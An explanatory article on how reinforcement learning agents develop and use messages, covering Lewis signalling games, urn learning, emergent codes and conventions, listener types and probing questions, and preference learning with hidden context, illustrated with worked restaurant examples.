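# Pragmatic communication between reinforcement learning agents: how an utterance gets its meaning from the listener's preferences

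## Agents that learn to talk by trial and reward

Reinforcement learning agents communicate pragmatically when the effect of a message depends on who receives it and in what circumstances. These agents are programs that learn by trial and error. They act, receive a score for the outcome, and shift towards whatever scored well. When two agents share a task and one has information that the other lacks, they can often do better by sending each other messages. They need no common language at the start, and in many experiments they develop one. Research on the subject draws on philosophy of language, game theory and linguistics as well as machine learning. The main difficulty is that a speaking agent has to find out how its messages will affect a particular listener without access to that listener's internal workings.

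### Learning from reward

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy specifies which action it takes in each state, or the probability of each action. The agent's goal is to maximize its return, which is the sum of its future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number below 1. Saying that an agent "prefers" one outcome to another means only that its reward function ranks the first higher.

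The value of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) illustrates this with a corridor of three cells, where the agent can step left or right. A step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The only reward is 1, for entering the right-hand cell, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. From the middle cell, stepping right is worth 0.8 (the chance of arriving at once) plus 0.2 × 0.9 times the value of trying again from the middle. Solving gives 0.8/0.82, or about 0.976. Stepping left is worth only about 0.79, because the agent then has to walk back, so a policy that takes the more valuable action goes right.

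A learning agent does not start out knowing how much reward each action brings. In one family of methods, it estimates the reward for each action and, after trying one, moves that estimate towards the reward it received. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally picks one at random, since otherwise it might never discover that a neglected action was better. Another family adjusts the policy directly, without estimates, making an action more likely after it has brought a reward. With either method, the agent observes its reward but not the reason for it, which becomes a problem when the reward depends on another agent.

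### A message is one more action

Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) state in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that agents have a reason to communicate only when there are several of them and none sees the whole situation.

The value of communication varies a lot with the task. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two rescuers look for one victim, who is behind the left or the right door with equal probability. Each rescuer has a private clue that is accurate 80 per cent of the time. They score 10 if both enter the victim's door and −10 if both enter the empty one, and they lose points if they split up. When splitting up loses 2 points, their best silent plan is for each to follow its own clue, which scores 5.36 on average. When it loses 20, their best silent plan is to ignore the clues and always enter the same door, which scores 0 on average.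 A planner who saw both clues would average 6 in either case, so comparing clues by radio would raise the rescuers' average by 0.64 with the smaller penalty and by 6 with the larger one, although the clues are equally accurate in both.

Researchers model the radio by giving the agents a second kind of action. In the set-up of Foerster and colleagues, an agent picks an environment action at every step, such as entering a door, and a communication action, which the other agents observe but which has no direct effect on the environment or the reward. The agent that sends a message is the speaker and the agent that responds is the listener (much of the literature uses "sender" and "receiver"), and one agent may take both roles in turn. A message, or utterance, affects the world only through the listener's response. Game theorists call it cheap talk when sending it uses up nothing the speaker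 needs. A rescuer calling "left" over the radio is cheap talk, but it would not be if the call drained a battery the rescuer needed for something else.

The message itself earns no reward, so the speaker can learn about its messages only from what the listener does. Foerster and colleagues explain that this makes learning hard because a useful message brings a reward only if the listener interprets it correctly and acts on it. Otherwise, the speaker learns to avoid that message. The speaker therefore cannot tell a bad message from a good one sent before the listener has learned how to use it. The two agents have to find matching ways of sending and interpreting messages at about the same time, which seldom happens through random exploration.

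Foerster and colleagues eased the difficulty by passing error signals back from the listener's neural network to the speaker's during training, so that the speaker received detailed corrections as well as a score. The method is effective, but Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) observe in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* that two networks joined in this way amount to a single large one. When the agents have only discrete symbols and a reward, each treats the other as part of its environment, and, like people, they have no access to each other's internal states.

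### Codes made from scratch

Most experiments on the subject use some version of the referential game, in which a speaker sees a target and a listener must identify it from the speaker's message. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, used photographs covering 463 everyday concepts. In each round, the speaker sees two pictures, say a dog and a car, knows which is the target, and sends one symbol from a fixed list of 10 or 100. The symbols have no meaning at the outset. The listener sees the symbol and the two pictures, in random order, and chooses a picture. Both agents receive 1 if it chooses the target and 0 otherwise, and this score is their only guidance. After 50,000 training games, the pairs of agents succeeded in 99 to 100 per cent of test rounds.

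Such a pair ends up with an emergent language, a code that agents develop by training on a shared task, without anyone supplying the messages in advance. It need not look like a human language, and Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026) warn in *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* that without careful experimental design it may contain no "words" in the familiar sense. Some emergent languages do have a visible structure. In an experiment by Serhii Havrylov and Ivan Titov, described by Lazaridou and Baroni, the agents' message for a pizza was 5261 2250 5211, where the first number stood for food, the second for baked food and the third for pizza.

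Any other numbers would have worked as well, and the choice does no harm as long as the two agents that trained together stay together. In this kind of training, called self-play, agents practise only with copies of themselves or with a fixed partner. Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs to test whether they understand each other. Garrido-Merchán shows how much the two results can differ. Two agents each send one of two symbols, and they score 1 if the symbols match and 0 if they don't. One training run settles on always sending the first symbol, and a second run on always sending the second, so each pair has a perfect score. But an agent from one run paired with an agent from the other scores 0, and the average score across the runs doesn't reveal this incompatibility.

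*The rise and evolution of a referential code* (2026) traces the formal foundation of the game these agents play to the signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. In Lewis's game, a sender and a receiver solve a recurring coordination problem through a convention of meaning. Economists took up the same kind of game as cheap talk, and in 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a speaker can convey when its interests differ from the listener's. In 2010 the philosopher Brian Skyrms showed that signalling conventions can arise through evolution or reinforcement learning without any prior agreement. Computer simulations of the time mostly used small, hand-built agents. Bailey and colleagues date the arrival of deep learning (large neural networks with many layers) in this research to the work of Foerster and colleagues in 2016. *Emergent Language* (Peters,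 Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a review of 181 publications, places the upsurge in the research between 2016 and 2018. Many speakers are now language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of human text. According to *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a language model inherits the meanings of its words from that text and can often coordinate with a new partner without first working out a protocol.

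### What a sentence does in context

A common language removes much of the trouble over codes, but even two native speakers of English can misunderstand each other. Linguists separate semantics, the literal meaning of expressions, from pragmatics, which studies how context contributes to what a speaker conveys. "Can you close the window?" is literally a question about ability. A dinner guest who answers "yes" and stays seated has understood the literal meaning but missed the request. A guest who gets up to close it has noticed that the room is cold, realized that the host can hardly doubt an adult's ability to shut a window, and concluded that the host wants it shut. This is pragmatic inference, which means working out what a message conveys by reasoning about why the speaker chose it. If a physiotherapist asks a patient with an injured shoulder the same question, it may really be about ability,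 and "yes" may be a complete answer.

*Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (Fried, Tomlin and colleagues, 2022) gives more examples of speakers who say less than they mean and rely on the listener to supply the rest. "It's nice out today" can be an invitation, a comparison with yesterday's weather, or a joke if it is raining. Someone who says that some of the apples are red usually conveys that some are not, because they could have said "all" but didn't. When a cook asks for "the knife", the listener has to work out from the food on the table whether the cook wants a bread knife or a steak knife.

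The idea that utterances are acts, such as requesting or promising, goes back to the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle. Chen and colleagues argue that it carries over naturally to agents that learn from reward, since for them sending a message is already an action, and its value depends on what it contributes to later reward. On this view, "Can you close the window?" is a good message to the extent that it gets the window closed. The philosophical account also relies on shared conventions and reasoning about intentions, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that learning from reward replaces both with experience. An agent might learn that the request works in cold rooms without knowing why, and as long as its listeners all behave alike, nobody could tell it apart from an agent that does know.

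### A listener the speaker cannot see into

Listeners do not all behave alike, and a short formula shows where they enter. Suppose a speaker sends a message *m* and the listener then gives some response *a*, which brings the speaker a reward *r*(*a*). The value of the message is

Q(*m*) = Σ P(*a* | *m*, listener) × *r*(*a*),

where the sum runs over all the responses the listener might give. In words, it is the speaker's average reward over those responses, each weighted by how likely this listener is to give it after hearing *m*. The speaker's own preferences sit entirely in *r*. The message appears only in the other factor, and so does the listener. Swap the listener for another, and the same message can gain or lose all its value while the speaker's preferences stay exactly as they were.

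Garrido-Merchán states as a proposition that an agent whose partners all keep to fixed policies faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem. A listener whose habits never change is then part of the environment. The result no longer applies once the listener is also learning, because the speaker's estimates from earlier conversations go out of date. It is also less useful when the speaker meets many listeners and cannot tell them apart. Game theorists call an agent's private information its type. Here, a listener's type is everything hidden about the listener that changes its response: what it prefers, what it knows, which code it uses, and how deeply it reasons about the speaker. A speaker that ignores types still learns a value for each message, but this value is an average over all the listeners it has talked to and may be wrong for every one of them.

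Suppose an asker who likes hot food arrives in a town with two restaurants and does not know which one serves it. The locals know both places, and when somebody asks "Which one is better?" they recommend the one they like themselves. A local who likes hot food sends the asker to the right restaurant, while a local who prefers cold dishes answers the same question just as honestly and sends the asker to the other one. The asker is the speaker, the question is the message, the recommendation is the listener's response, and the reward comes only when the asker eats dinner.

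A cold dinner gives the asker a low score, which could have several explanations. The question may have been a bad one to ask anyone. This local may have different tastes, may use "better" to mean cheaper, or may never have eaten at the other place. Each explanation calls for a different response, but the score is the same for all of them. The asker cannot learn about the other place from a local who has never eaten there, but a local with the opposite taste is as useful as one with the same taste, as long as the asker knows their tastes are opposite and goes to the restaurant the local did not recommend.

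## How a message comes to mean something between two agents

Suppose the asker and the local from the restaurant example share no language, but the local can hold up a red card or a blue one. Each evening the hot food is equally likely to be at the left or the right restaurant, and only the local knows which. The asker sees the card and walks to one of the restaurants. Both score 1 if the asker finds hot food and 0 otherwise. Their roles have swapped, so the local is now the speaker, who sends the message, and the asker is the listener, who responds.

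### From random cards to a code

This is the smallest version of Lewis's signalling game. Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, describes a signalling system as a pair of strategies that coordinate perfectly and so earn the highest possible payoff. The card game has two such systems, and in both the asker goes in the direction the card stands for. In one, red stands for left and blue for right. In the other, the colours are swapped.

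Freeborn describes the learning with urns. The local has one urn for evenings when the hot food is on the left and one for evenings when it is on the right, and each urn starts with a red ball and a blue ball. The asker has an urn for each colour of card, and each urn starts with a ball marked "left" and a ball marked "right". To choose, an agent draws a ball at random from the relevant urn and puts it back. After a success, each agent adds another ball of the kind it drew to that urn, and after a failure, neither changes anything.

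On the first evening the pair has an even chance of success. Suppose the hot food is on the left, the local draws red, and the asker draws "left". The local's left urn now holds two red balls and one blue, and the asker's red urn holds two "left" balls and one "right". The next time the food is on the left, they succeed with probability 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 11/18, or 61 per cent. When it is on the right, their chance is only 5/12, because the local still shows red half the time and the asker is now more likely to go left on seeing red. Averaged over both cases, their chance is 37/72, barely better than guessing. A success with blue when the food is on the right raises the average to 5/9, and after ten successes of each kind it is about 85 per cent. If the first lucky draw had been blue, the same process would have favoured the opposite code.

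The slow start has a simple explanation, which Lőrincz, Gyenes and colleagues, in *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication*, give for a very similar game with a reward of 1 for a right guess and −1 for a wrong one. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the local shows red when the food is on the left and on the right, and let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that the asker goes left on seeing red and on seeing blue. The average reward is then

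(p₁ − p₂) × (q₁ − q₂).

Each bracket measures how sharply one agent distinguishes the two cases. If the asker treats both cards alike, the second bracket is 0, and the local gains nothing by using the cards more carefully. After the single success above, both brackets equal 1/6 and the average reward is 1/36. If showing or reading a card carries a penalty, it applies from the first evening, while the benefit is still tiny, so the agents may learn to stop communicating before they have a code. In the simulations of Lőrincz and colleagues, agents that did not model each other succeeded less often as this penalty rose. The difficulty disappears if one agent's habits stay fixed, because the other can then learn them.

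Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, cite a 2009 proof that when the cards are free, agents who follow the urn rule eventually reach a signalling system if there are two situations, two messages and two responses. They prove that in larger games the average payoff tends upwards but may settle below the maximum. With three restaurants and three cards, for instance, the local may use two cards for the first restaurant and one card for both of the others, so the pair succeeds two times in three. To improve, the local would have to reassign one of the first restaurant's two cards and the asker would have to reinterpret it on the same evening, since neither gains by changing alone.

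Unequal odds can also keep a code from forming. If the left restaurant serves the hot food nine evenings in ten, an asker who ignores the cards and always goes left is already right that often. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, note that populations in evolutionary models with unequal odds often end up sending one message whatever the situation.

### Why the code is arbitrary

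The choice of red to mean "left" is arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) summarizes Lewis's account of a convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. Driving on the right is the standard example. Each driver has reason to do it because the others do, and driving on the left would work as well if everyone did it. Under Lewis's definition, a regularity counts as a convention only if it has a workable alternative like this. He also required common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows that the others conform, knows that the others know this, and so on. The urn agents have the arbitrary regularity without any of this knowledge.

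The number of one-to-one codes grows quickly with the number of situations. With n situations and n messages, the speaker can assign any of the n messages to the first situation, any of the remaining n − 1 to the second, and so on, which gives n! codes. All of them earn the same perfect score. If nothing in the training favours one code over another, two pairs that train separately will each end up with one of these codes at random.

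Suppose the speaker from one pair is matched with the listener from the other. The speaker's message for any situation is equally likely to stand for each of the n situations in the listener's code, so the listener is right with probability 1/n. Over all n situations, the listener interprets n × 1/n = 1 message correctly on average, however large n is. A listener that guessed without looking at the message would do equally well.

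With two restaurants there are only two codes, so half of mixed pairs understand each other perfectly and half fail every time, for an average success rate of 50 per cent. With five situations there are 120 codes, and the average falls to 20 per cent. Only 1 in 120 mixed pairs gets every situation right, while 44 in 120 get every situation wrong, which is worse than guessing.

The calculation assumes that training favors no solution over another, which often isn't quite true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several philosophers treat arbitrariness as a matter of degree that depends on how likely a particular solution was to emerge. If both locals find the red card easier to reach and both towns have hot food on the left most evenings, red will probably come to mean left in both places. Any bias the two pairs share raises their agreement above 1/n.

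### Two ways for a message to have meaning

A listener can learn something from a message about the speaker's situation, and an observer can learn something from it about what the listener will do. Freeborn, following Skyrms, measures both in bits. The information that a message *m* carries about a situation *s* is

log₂ [ P(*s* | *m*) / P(*s*) ],

which compares the probability of the situation once the message is known with its probability beforehand. The same formula with the listener's act in place of the situation gives the information about the act. Before any learning both quantities are 0. After the one lucky evening in the card game, red carries about 0.19 bits about the hot food being on the left and about 0.16 bits about the asker going left. Once the pair has a signalling system, both figures are 1 bit, which is all there is to know about a choice between two equally likely options.

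These two measures can both be at their maximum while communication fails completely. Suppose a local uses red to mean left, but the asker, who trained with somebody else, goes right when shown red. Anyone who knew the local's habits could tell from the card where the hot food is, and anyone who knew the asker's could predict which way the asker would go, but the asker still goes the wrong way and gets cold food every night. Shea and colleagues point out that a message carries the same information about the world whether the listener responds with the best act or the worst one.

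For this reason they also define functional content, the situations in which the listener's response to a message is beneficial and so helps to keep both agents using the message as they do. Functional content exists only when the agents' habits have settled into an equilibrium, in which neither could do better by changing alone. The mismatched local and asker have no such equilibrium, so their cards carry information but no functional content.

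The two notions can differ even when communication works. In one example from Shea and colleagues, there are three equally likely situations and only two messages. The speaker sends the first message in situations 1 and 2 and the second in situation 3. The listener responds to the first message with an act that earns both agents a reward of 7 in situation 1 and 4 in situation 2. The first message therefore conveys that the situation is 1 or 2, with equal odds. But the agents could average at most 4 without messages, so the message gains them nothing in situation 2. Its functional content is situation 1 alone, because only that situation gives them a reason to keep using it.

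### Messages that nobody uses

A message can carry information about the speaker without affecting the listener. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms positive signalling and positive listening. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does, and positive listening if a change in the message it receives would change its behaviour. The paper showed that positive signalling can arise between neural networks without positive listening, even though it seems a speaker should have no reason to send informative messages that nobody heeds.

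Their agents played one-round games in which each agent's payoff depended on both agents' actions and their interests only partly aligned. Both saw the full payoff table, which changed every round, and they exchanged messages before acting at the same time. After training, an agent's message was a good predictor of its own next action, so by the usual measures the agents had learned to announce their intentions.

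Lowe and colleagues then computed how the listener's choice of action would change if it received each of the other possible messages instead. The change was negligible in 89 per cent of the games with two actions per player and in 99.9 per cent of those with eight. They also trained new agents and replaced every message with a random one before delivery, so that no message could help. The link between an agent's messages and its own actions was about as strong as with real messages (0.198 on their scale, against 0.202).

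The link between messages and actions was a side effect of how Lowe and colleagues built the agents. One network produced both, and to choose an action it first sorted the games by the action it would take. The message output reflected this sorting even when they did not train it. With separate networks for actions and messages, the measure of this link fell to 0.028. The listeners had little use for the messages anyway, because they could predict the other agent's action about as well from the payoff table.

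Much of the evidence in research on emergent languages, such as a chart of which message accompanies which picture, shows only signalling, not that the messages affect the listener. In a plain referential game, a high score is enough to show that the messages work, because the listener has no other way to identify the target. In richer settings, the score may come from better play instead. Switching the channel off after training is also a poor test, because a network can fail on unfamiliar input even if the messages it used to receive were worthless. Changing the message and observing how the listener responds is more reliable, though the version in this study measures effects only one action ahead and would miss a message whose effect comes later.

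### What a speaker gains by suiting its listener

Even when the listener responds, communication can fall short because the messages are ambiguous or because the listener misreads them. *Emergent Communication* (Rita, Pietquin and colleagues, 2022) separates these two causes mathematically. In its main game, the speaker sees an object and the listener has to reconstruct it from the message. Both agents try to reduce a loss of log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the listener gives to the true object, so the loss rises as p falls.

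The separation uses an ideal listener, one that knows the speaker's habits exactly and works out from the message how probable each object is. The loss is then the sum of two parts:

loss = H(X | M) + average of D(ideal listener ‖ actual listener).

The information loss H(X | M) is the uncertainty about the object X that remains even for the ideal listener after it receives the message M. It is 0 when every message stands for a single object. The co-adaptation loss D measures how far the actual listener's probabilities are from the ideal listener's, and it is 0 when they are equal.

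If the local always shows red for left and blue for right, the information loss is 0. An asker who is still learning and gives the correct restaurant a probability of 3/4 has a loss of log₂(4/3), about 0.42 bits, all of it co-adaptation loss. If the local shows red every evening, even an ideal asker can only give each restaurant a probability of 1/2, and the information loss is 1 bit.

The listener can reduce only the co-adaptation loss. The speaker can reduce both losses, so it has an incentive to choose messages that its particular listener already finds easy to read. This incentive weakens as the listener approaches the ideal. It can be useful. When Rita and colleagues removed it from the speaker's training, the resulting codes did about 15 percentage points worse on objects the agents had not seen.

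Two agents can also adapt to each other too closely. Rita and colleagues trained a speaker and a listener on 4,000 objects out of a possible million, each with six attributes. The information loss soon fell to almost nothing on both familiar and unfamiliar objects. The co-adaptation loss kept falling for familiar objects but rose for unfamiliar ones, which means that the agents were adapting to each other in ways that worked only for the objects they had trained on. To test the code, Rita and colleagues trained a fresh listener on the speaker's messages and gave it new objects. It recovered 58 per cent of the attributes. When they instead restarted the training listener after every update to the speaker, and stopped its training before it overfitted, a fresh listener recovered 95 per cent.

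All of this assumes that speaker and listener earn the same reward. If they don't, the speaker's loss has a third part, the average amount by which the listener's reward exceeds the speaker's. Suppose the asker still scores 1 for hot food, but the local now scores 1 whenever the asker goes left, and each agent's loss is 1 minus its reward. If the cards are accurate and the asker reads them perfectly, the information and co-adaptation losses are 0. The asker averages 1 and the local ½, so the third part is ½, and so is the local's total loss. If the local shows red every evening and the asker keeps going left, the information loss rises to ½. But the asker now averages ½ and the local 1, so the third part falls to −½ and the local's total loss is 0. The local therefore does best by showing cards that carry no information, as long as the asker keeps following them.

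### From a pair to a community

A code belongs to a single agent, so the local's habit of showing red for left is a code even if nobody else can read it. A convention belongs to a community whose members use the same messages for the same things, so two members who have never met can understand each other. Two partners may also make a temporary agreement, which commits no one else, to use a message for one task and then drop it, as people do when they call a restaurant "the noisy one" for an evening. If the same two agents always work together, a code, a convention and a temporary agreement all produce the same high score, so researchers have to change the partners to tell them apart.

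Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, trained populations of neural agents with no human language to copy. In each interaction, two randomly drawn agents look at the same scene, such as ten photographs of faces. The speaker chooses one of 100 symbols to indicate a target, and the listener points at an item. Over time, every agent takes both roles.

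The speaker learns only when the listener points at the target, and it then becomes more likely to use the same symbol for that kind of target. The listener learns after every interaction, because it finds out which item the speaker meant even when it pointed at the wrong one. It strengthens its association between the symbol and the target. It also imitates the speaker, becoming more likely to use that symbol when it speaks.

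To measure conventionality, Toquebiau and colleagues calculated the probability that two random members of the population would use the same symbol for the same target in the same scene. They compared their design with populations in which half the agents only ever spoke and the other half only listened. These are the results for the faces, with ten agents and two million interactions:

| Training | Correct choices | Same symbol from two agents |
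|---|---|---|
| Alternating roles, with imitation | 97.4% | 82.7% |
| Alternating roles, no imitation | 98.6% | 68.4% |
| Fixed roles, no imitation | 88.5% | 13.8% |
| Fixed roles, with imitation | 86.1% | 18.9% |

In the fixed-role populations, agents communicated fairly well without a convention because each speaker had its own code and the listeners had learned them all. Alternating roles increased agreement far more than the imitation built into the learning rule did. An agent uses the same network to speak and to listen, so what it learns by understanding others also changes how it speaks. Agreement also held in larger populations. On a set of everyday photographs, populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents all reached a conventionality of about 92 per cent, and success declined only from 99 to 96 per cent.

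Changing partners often also helped. In populations of 100, Toquebiau and colleagues kept the same two agents together for 10, 100 or 500 interactions before they changed partners, and success was lower the longer they stayed together. The researchers suspect that agents specialize to their current partner. The researchers also added a new agent to finished populations and trained it to understand the existing language. It needed about 10,000 interactions on average to reach 95 per cent success in populations that had learned without imitation, but fewer than 5,000 in those with the strongest imitation, and hence the most uniform usage. No agent ever left a population, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a convention when newcomers gradually replace the agents that created it.

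A convention also works only within the community that learned it. Like two separate pairs, two populations that train separately can each reach near-perfect agreement and still understand each other no better than chance if nothing biases them towards the same symbols. Some training methods are designed to avoid this by steering agents away from arbitrary codes.

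## The same question, different answers

Two people who speak the same language can answer the same question in opposite ways because they want different things. When a speaker knows its listener, it can value a message by averaging its reward over that listener's possible responses. When it doesn't, it has to average over listener types as well:

Q(*m*) = Σₜ b(*t*) × Σₐ P(*a* | *m*, *t*) × R(*a*, *t*)

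Here b(*t*) is the speaker's belief, the probability it gives to the listener being of type *t*. P(*a* | *m*, *t*) is its listener model, which predicts how likely a listener of type *t* is to give response *a* to message *m*. R(*a*, *t*) is the average reward when a listener of type *t* gives response *a*. When the speaker makes a request such as "Can you close the window?", it wants the response itself, and it hardly matters who gives it. When the speaker asks a question, the reward comes from what it does with the answer, and the same answer can lead to a good dinner if it comes from one listener and a bad dinner if it comes from another. The speaker has to act on the answer without observing the listener's type.

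To decide whether to ask at all, the speaker also needs to know how well it would do without asking. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a question as the best expected outcome after the answer minus the best expected outcome without it. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), an agent estimates this value by drawing a possible user intent from its belief, simulating the answer a user with that intent would give, revising its belief and scoring the action it would then take.

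### A town with two tastes

Suppose one of the two restaurants serves hot food and the other cold, and each is equally likely to be the hot one. Half the locals prefer hot food and half prefer cold. All of them know both places and answer honestly. Wherever the hot food is, half the locals recommend the left restaurant and half the right, so a recommendation from a random local carries log₂(½ / ½) = 0 bits about where the hot food is. If the asker knows the local's taste, the same recommendation carries log₂(1 / ½) = 1 bit, which is enough to identify the hot restaurant whichever taste the local has.

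An asker that follows every recommendation gets a hot dinner, with a reward of 1, from half of the locals and a cold one, with a reward of 0, from the other half. Its average reward is ½, the same as choosing at random. If asking carries a penalty of 0.05, the average falls to 0.45. A learning asker that keeps one running estimate for "Which one is better?" will therefore learn not to ask, although every local could have sent it to the right place. More experience doesn't help, because it only brings the estimate closer to 0.45.

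Asking "Which one serves hot food?" would avoid the problem, since both kinds of local would give the same answer. But an agent that learns from reward has to find out which of its messages get the same answer whatever the listener prefers, and sometimes none do. For example, someone who wants a film they will enjoy can't ask for one without bringing taste into the question.

### Asking about the listener first

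Suppose the asker has eaten at a third place, the Station Café, and knows that it serves only hot dishes. Asking a local "Do you like the Station Café?" is a probe, a message sent to learn about the listener. A "yes" shows that the local prefers hot food and a "no" that they prefer cold, unless they mean something unusual by "like". The asker then asks which of the two restaurants is better, follows the advice if their tastes match, and picks the other restaurant if they don't. Neither answer alone carries any information about where the hot food is, but together they carry 1 bit.

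Now suppose every answer has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. After a "yes" to the probe, the probability that the local likes hot food is 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9. The asker then gets a hot dinner if both answers were right (0.81) or both were wrong (0.01), which happens 82 per cent of the time.

| What the asker does | Hot dinners, accurate answers | Hot dinners, 10% wrong answers |
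|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% |
| Asks which is better | 50% | 50% |
| Sends only the probe | 50% | 50% |
| Sends one probe, then asks | 100% | 82% |
| Sends three probes, goes by the majority, then asks | 100% | 88% |
| Knows the taste for certain, then asks | 100% | 90% |

If each question reduces the asker's reward by *c*, the probe and the question that follows it reduce it by 2*c* and raise the chance of a hot dinner by 0.32. Asking both is worthwhile if *c* is below 0.16, about a sixth of the value of the dinner. Further probes add much less. If the asker consults the same local every evening, a probe mainly improves the first evening, because seeing both the recommendation and the food at the first dinner tells the asker as much as a probe would.

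The value of the probe also depends on how common each taste is in the town. If nine locals in ten like hot food, an asker that skips the probe and follows every recommendation already succeeds 82 per cent of the time. The probe doesn't help in this case, because a "no" only lowers the probability that the local likes hot food to one half, which gives the asker no reason to change its plan.

The table also shows a weakness in a common rule for deciding when to ask. In *Value of Information* (2026), an agent subtracts a penalty for asking from the value of each possible question, asks the question with the highest result and stops when none is above zero. The rule values each question as if the agent had to act straight after the answer, so it gives no value to either the probe or "Which one is better?" An agent that followed it would choose at random, even though asking two questions could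 have raised its chances to 82 per cent. To avoid this, the agent would have to look two questions ahead or count learning about the listener as a gain in itself.

The rule does better when a single answer is enough to change the decision. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023), a simulated car asked its passenger to choose between two manoeuvres only when the expected value of the answer exceeded a threshold. The passengers differed in preferred lane, speed and following distance. The car drove better by the passenger's own standards, and asked fewer questions, than cars that asked at random or whenever they were uncertain.

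A question also gives the listener information about the speaker. A local asked about the Station Café may think the asker wants to eat there. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, describe a robot that knows where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. If it shows its owner two movements that differ in height, and one of them also fails to stack the dishes, the owner concludes that the robot hasn't learned where to stack them. Habibian and colleagues chose questions that both informed the robot and showed people what it already knew, and the robot learned just as quickly.

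### World, taste and knowledge

The asker can also ask what the local knows. Suppose half the locals have eaten at only one of the two restaurants and recommend that one. Even if the asker knows the local's taste and all answers are accurate, it succeeds only three times in four. "Have you eaten at both?" identifies the uninformed locals, but it helps only if the asker can act on the answer, for example by asking someone else. If there is nobody else to ask, a "yes" makes success certain and a "no" leaves an even chance, but the asker uses the recommendation in the same way after either reply, so it still succeeds three times in four on average. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives a related condition, that an answer cannot have positive information value if it changes neither the agent's belief, nor what it is authorized to do, nor the value of its later actions.

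"Which one is better?" is useful when the asker knows the local's taste and the local knows the restaurants. If the asker is unsure of the local's taste, it is useful to ask a question that probes it, and a question about what the local knows is useful when there is another local to ask.

When several language models divide up a task, an agent with a question must choose which of the others to ask. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 824 records of such work and classified the errors made when one agent handed its work to another. Of these errors, 29 per cent involved missing information, 27 per cent inconsistent names or references, 7 per cent work sent to an agent with the wrong skills, and the rest faulty intermediate results. Lin and colleagues then trained a controller that decides at each handover whether to ask a question, which agent to ask and what to say. It raised accuracy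 by up to 4.69 per cent and added less than 10 per cent to cost and delay.

### Pooling the answers

Developers of chatbots face the town's problem on a large scale. They show people pairs of replies, ask which is better, and use the answers to fit a score for each reply. They then train the chatbot by reinforcement learning to write replies that score well. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data used to fit the scores, such as a person's taste or the instructions they worked under.

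Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the standard method ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule. A reply's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another reply, averaged over all the other replies. It reflects how many people prefer a reply but not how strongly. In their example, a chatbot advises school leavers on college admissions, and most of its users come from well-off families. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 point when the chatbot mentions the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, and the other 20 per cent gain 20. Mentioning the grant brings an average gain of 3.2 points per user, but most users prefer replies without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

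A better way of fitting the scores would not solve this. If the 20 per cent gained only 2 points, mentioning the grant would cause an average loss of 0.4 points and the chatbot would be right to leave it out, but the votes would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons cannot always recover average benefit. They also show that if people's judgements scatter around the average in the same way for every reply, as with ordinary random error, the fitted scores rank replies in the same order as average benefit.

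Their remedy is to learn a spread of scores for each reply, so that disagreement remains visible. They tested it on a dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, with no labels to show the model which was which. Differences between replies explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores when the model was trained on only the helpfulness half, 77 per cent with only the harmlessness half, and 53 per cent with both. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, an ordinary model fitted to the mixed data preferred the harmful reply 25 per cent of the time. A version that judged each reply by the low end of its spread did so 13 per cent of the time, and its accuracy at recognizing helpful replies was 66 per cent instead of 68. In the restaurant example, a spread would show the asker that the locals disagree but not which local likes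 what.

### Learning what one listener wants to hear

An agent that stays with one listener can learn that listener's preferences directly. *Learning What Information to Give in Partially Observed Domains* (Chitnis, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2018), an early study of this, simulated a robot that searches a place its human partner cannot see and chooses what to tell the partner, rather than what to ask. The partner's uncertainty is −Σ *w*ᵢ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the probability of each possibility and the weight *w*ᵢ is how much the partner cares about it. The partner scores a report by how much it reduces this weighted uncertainty.

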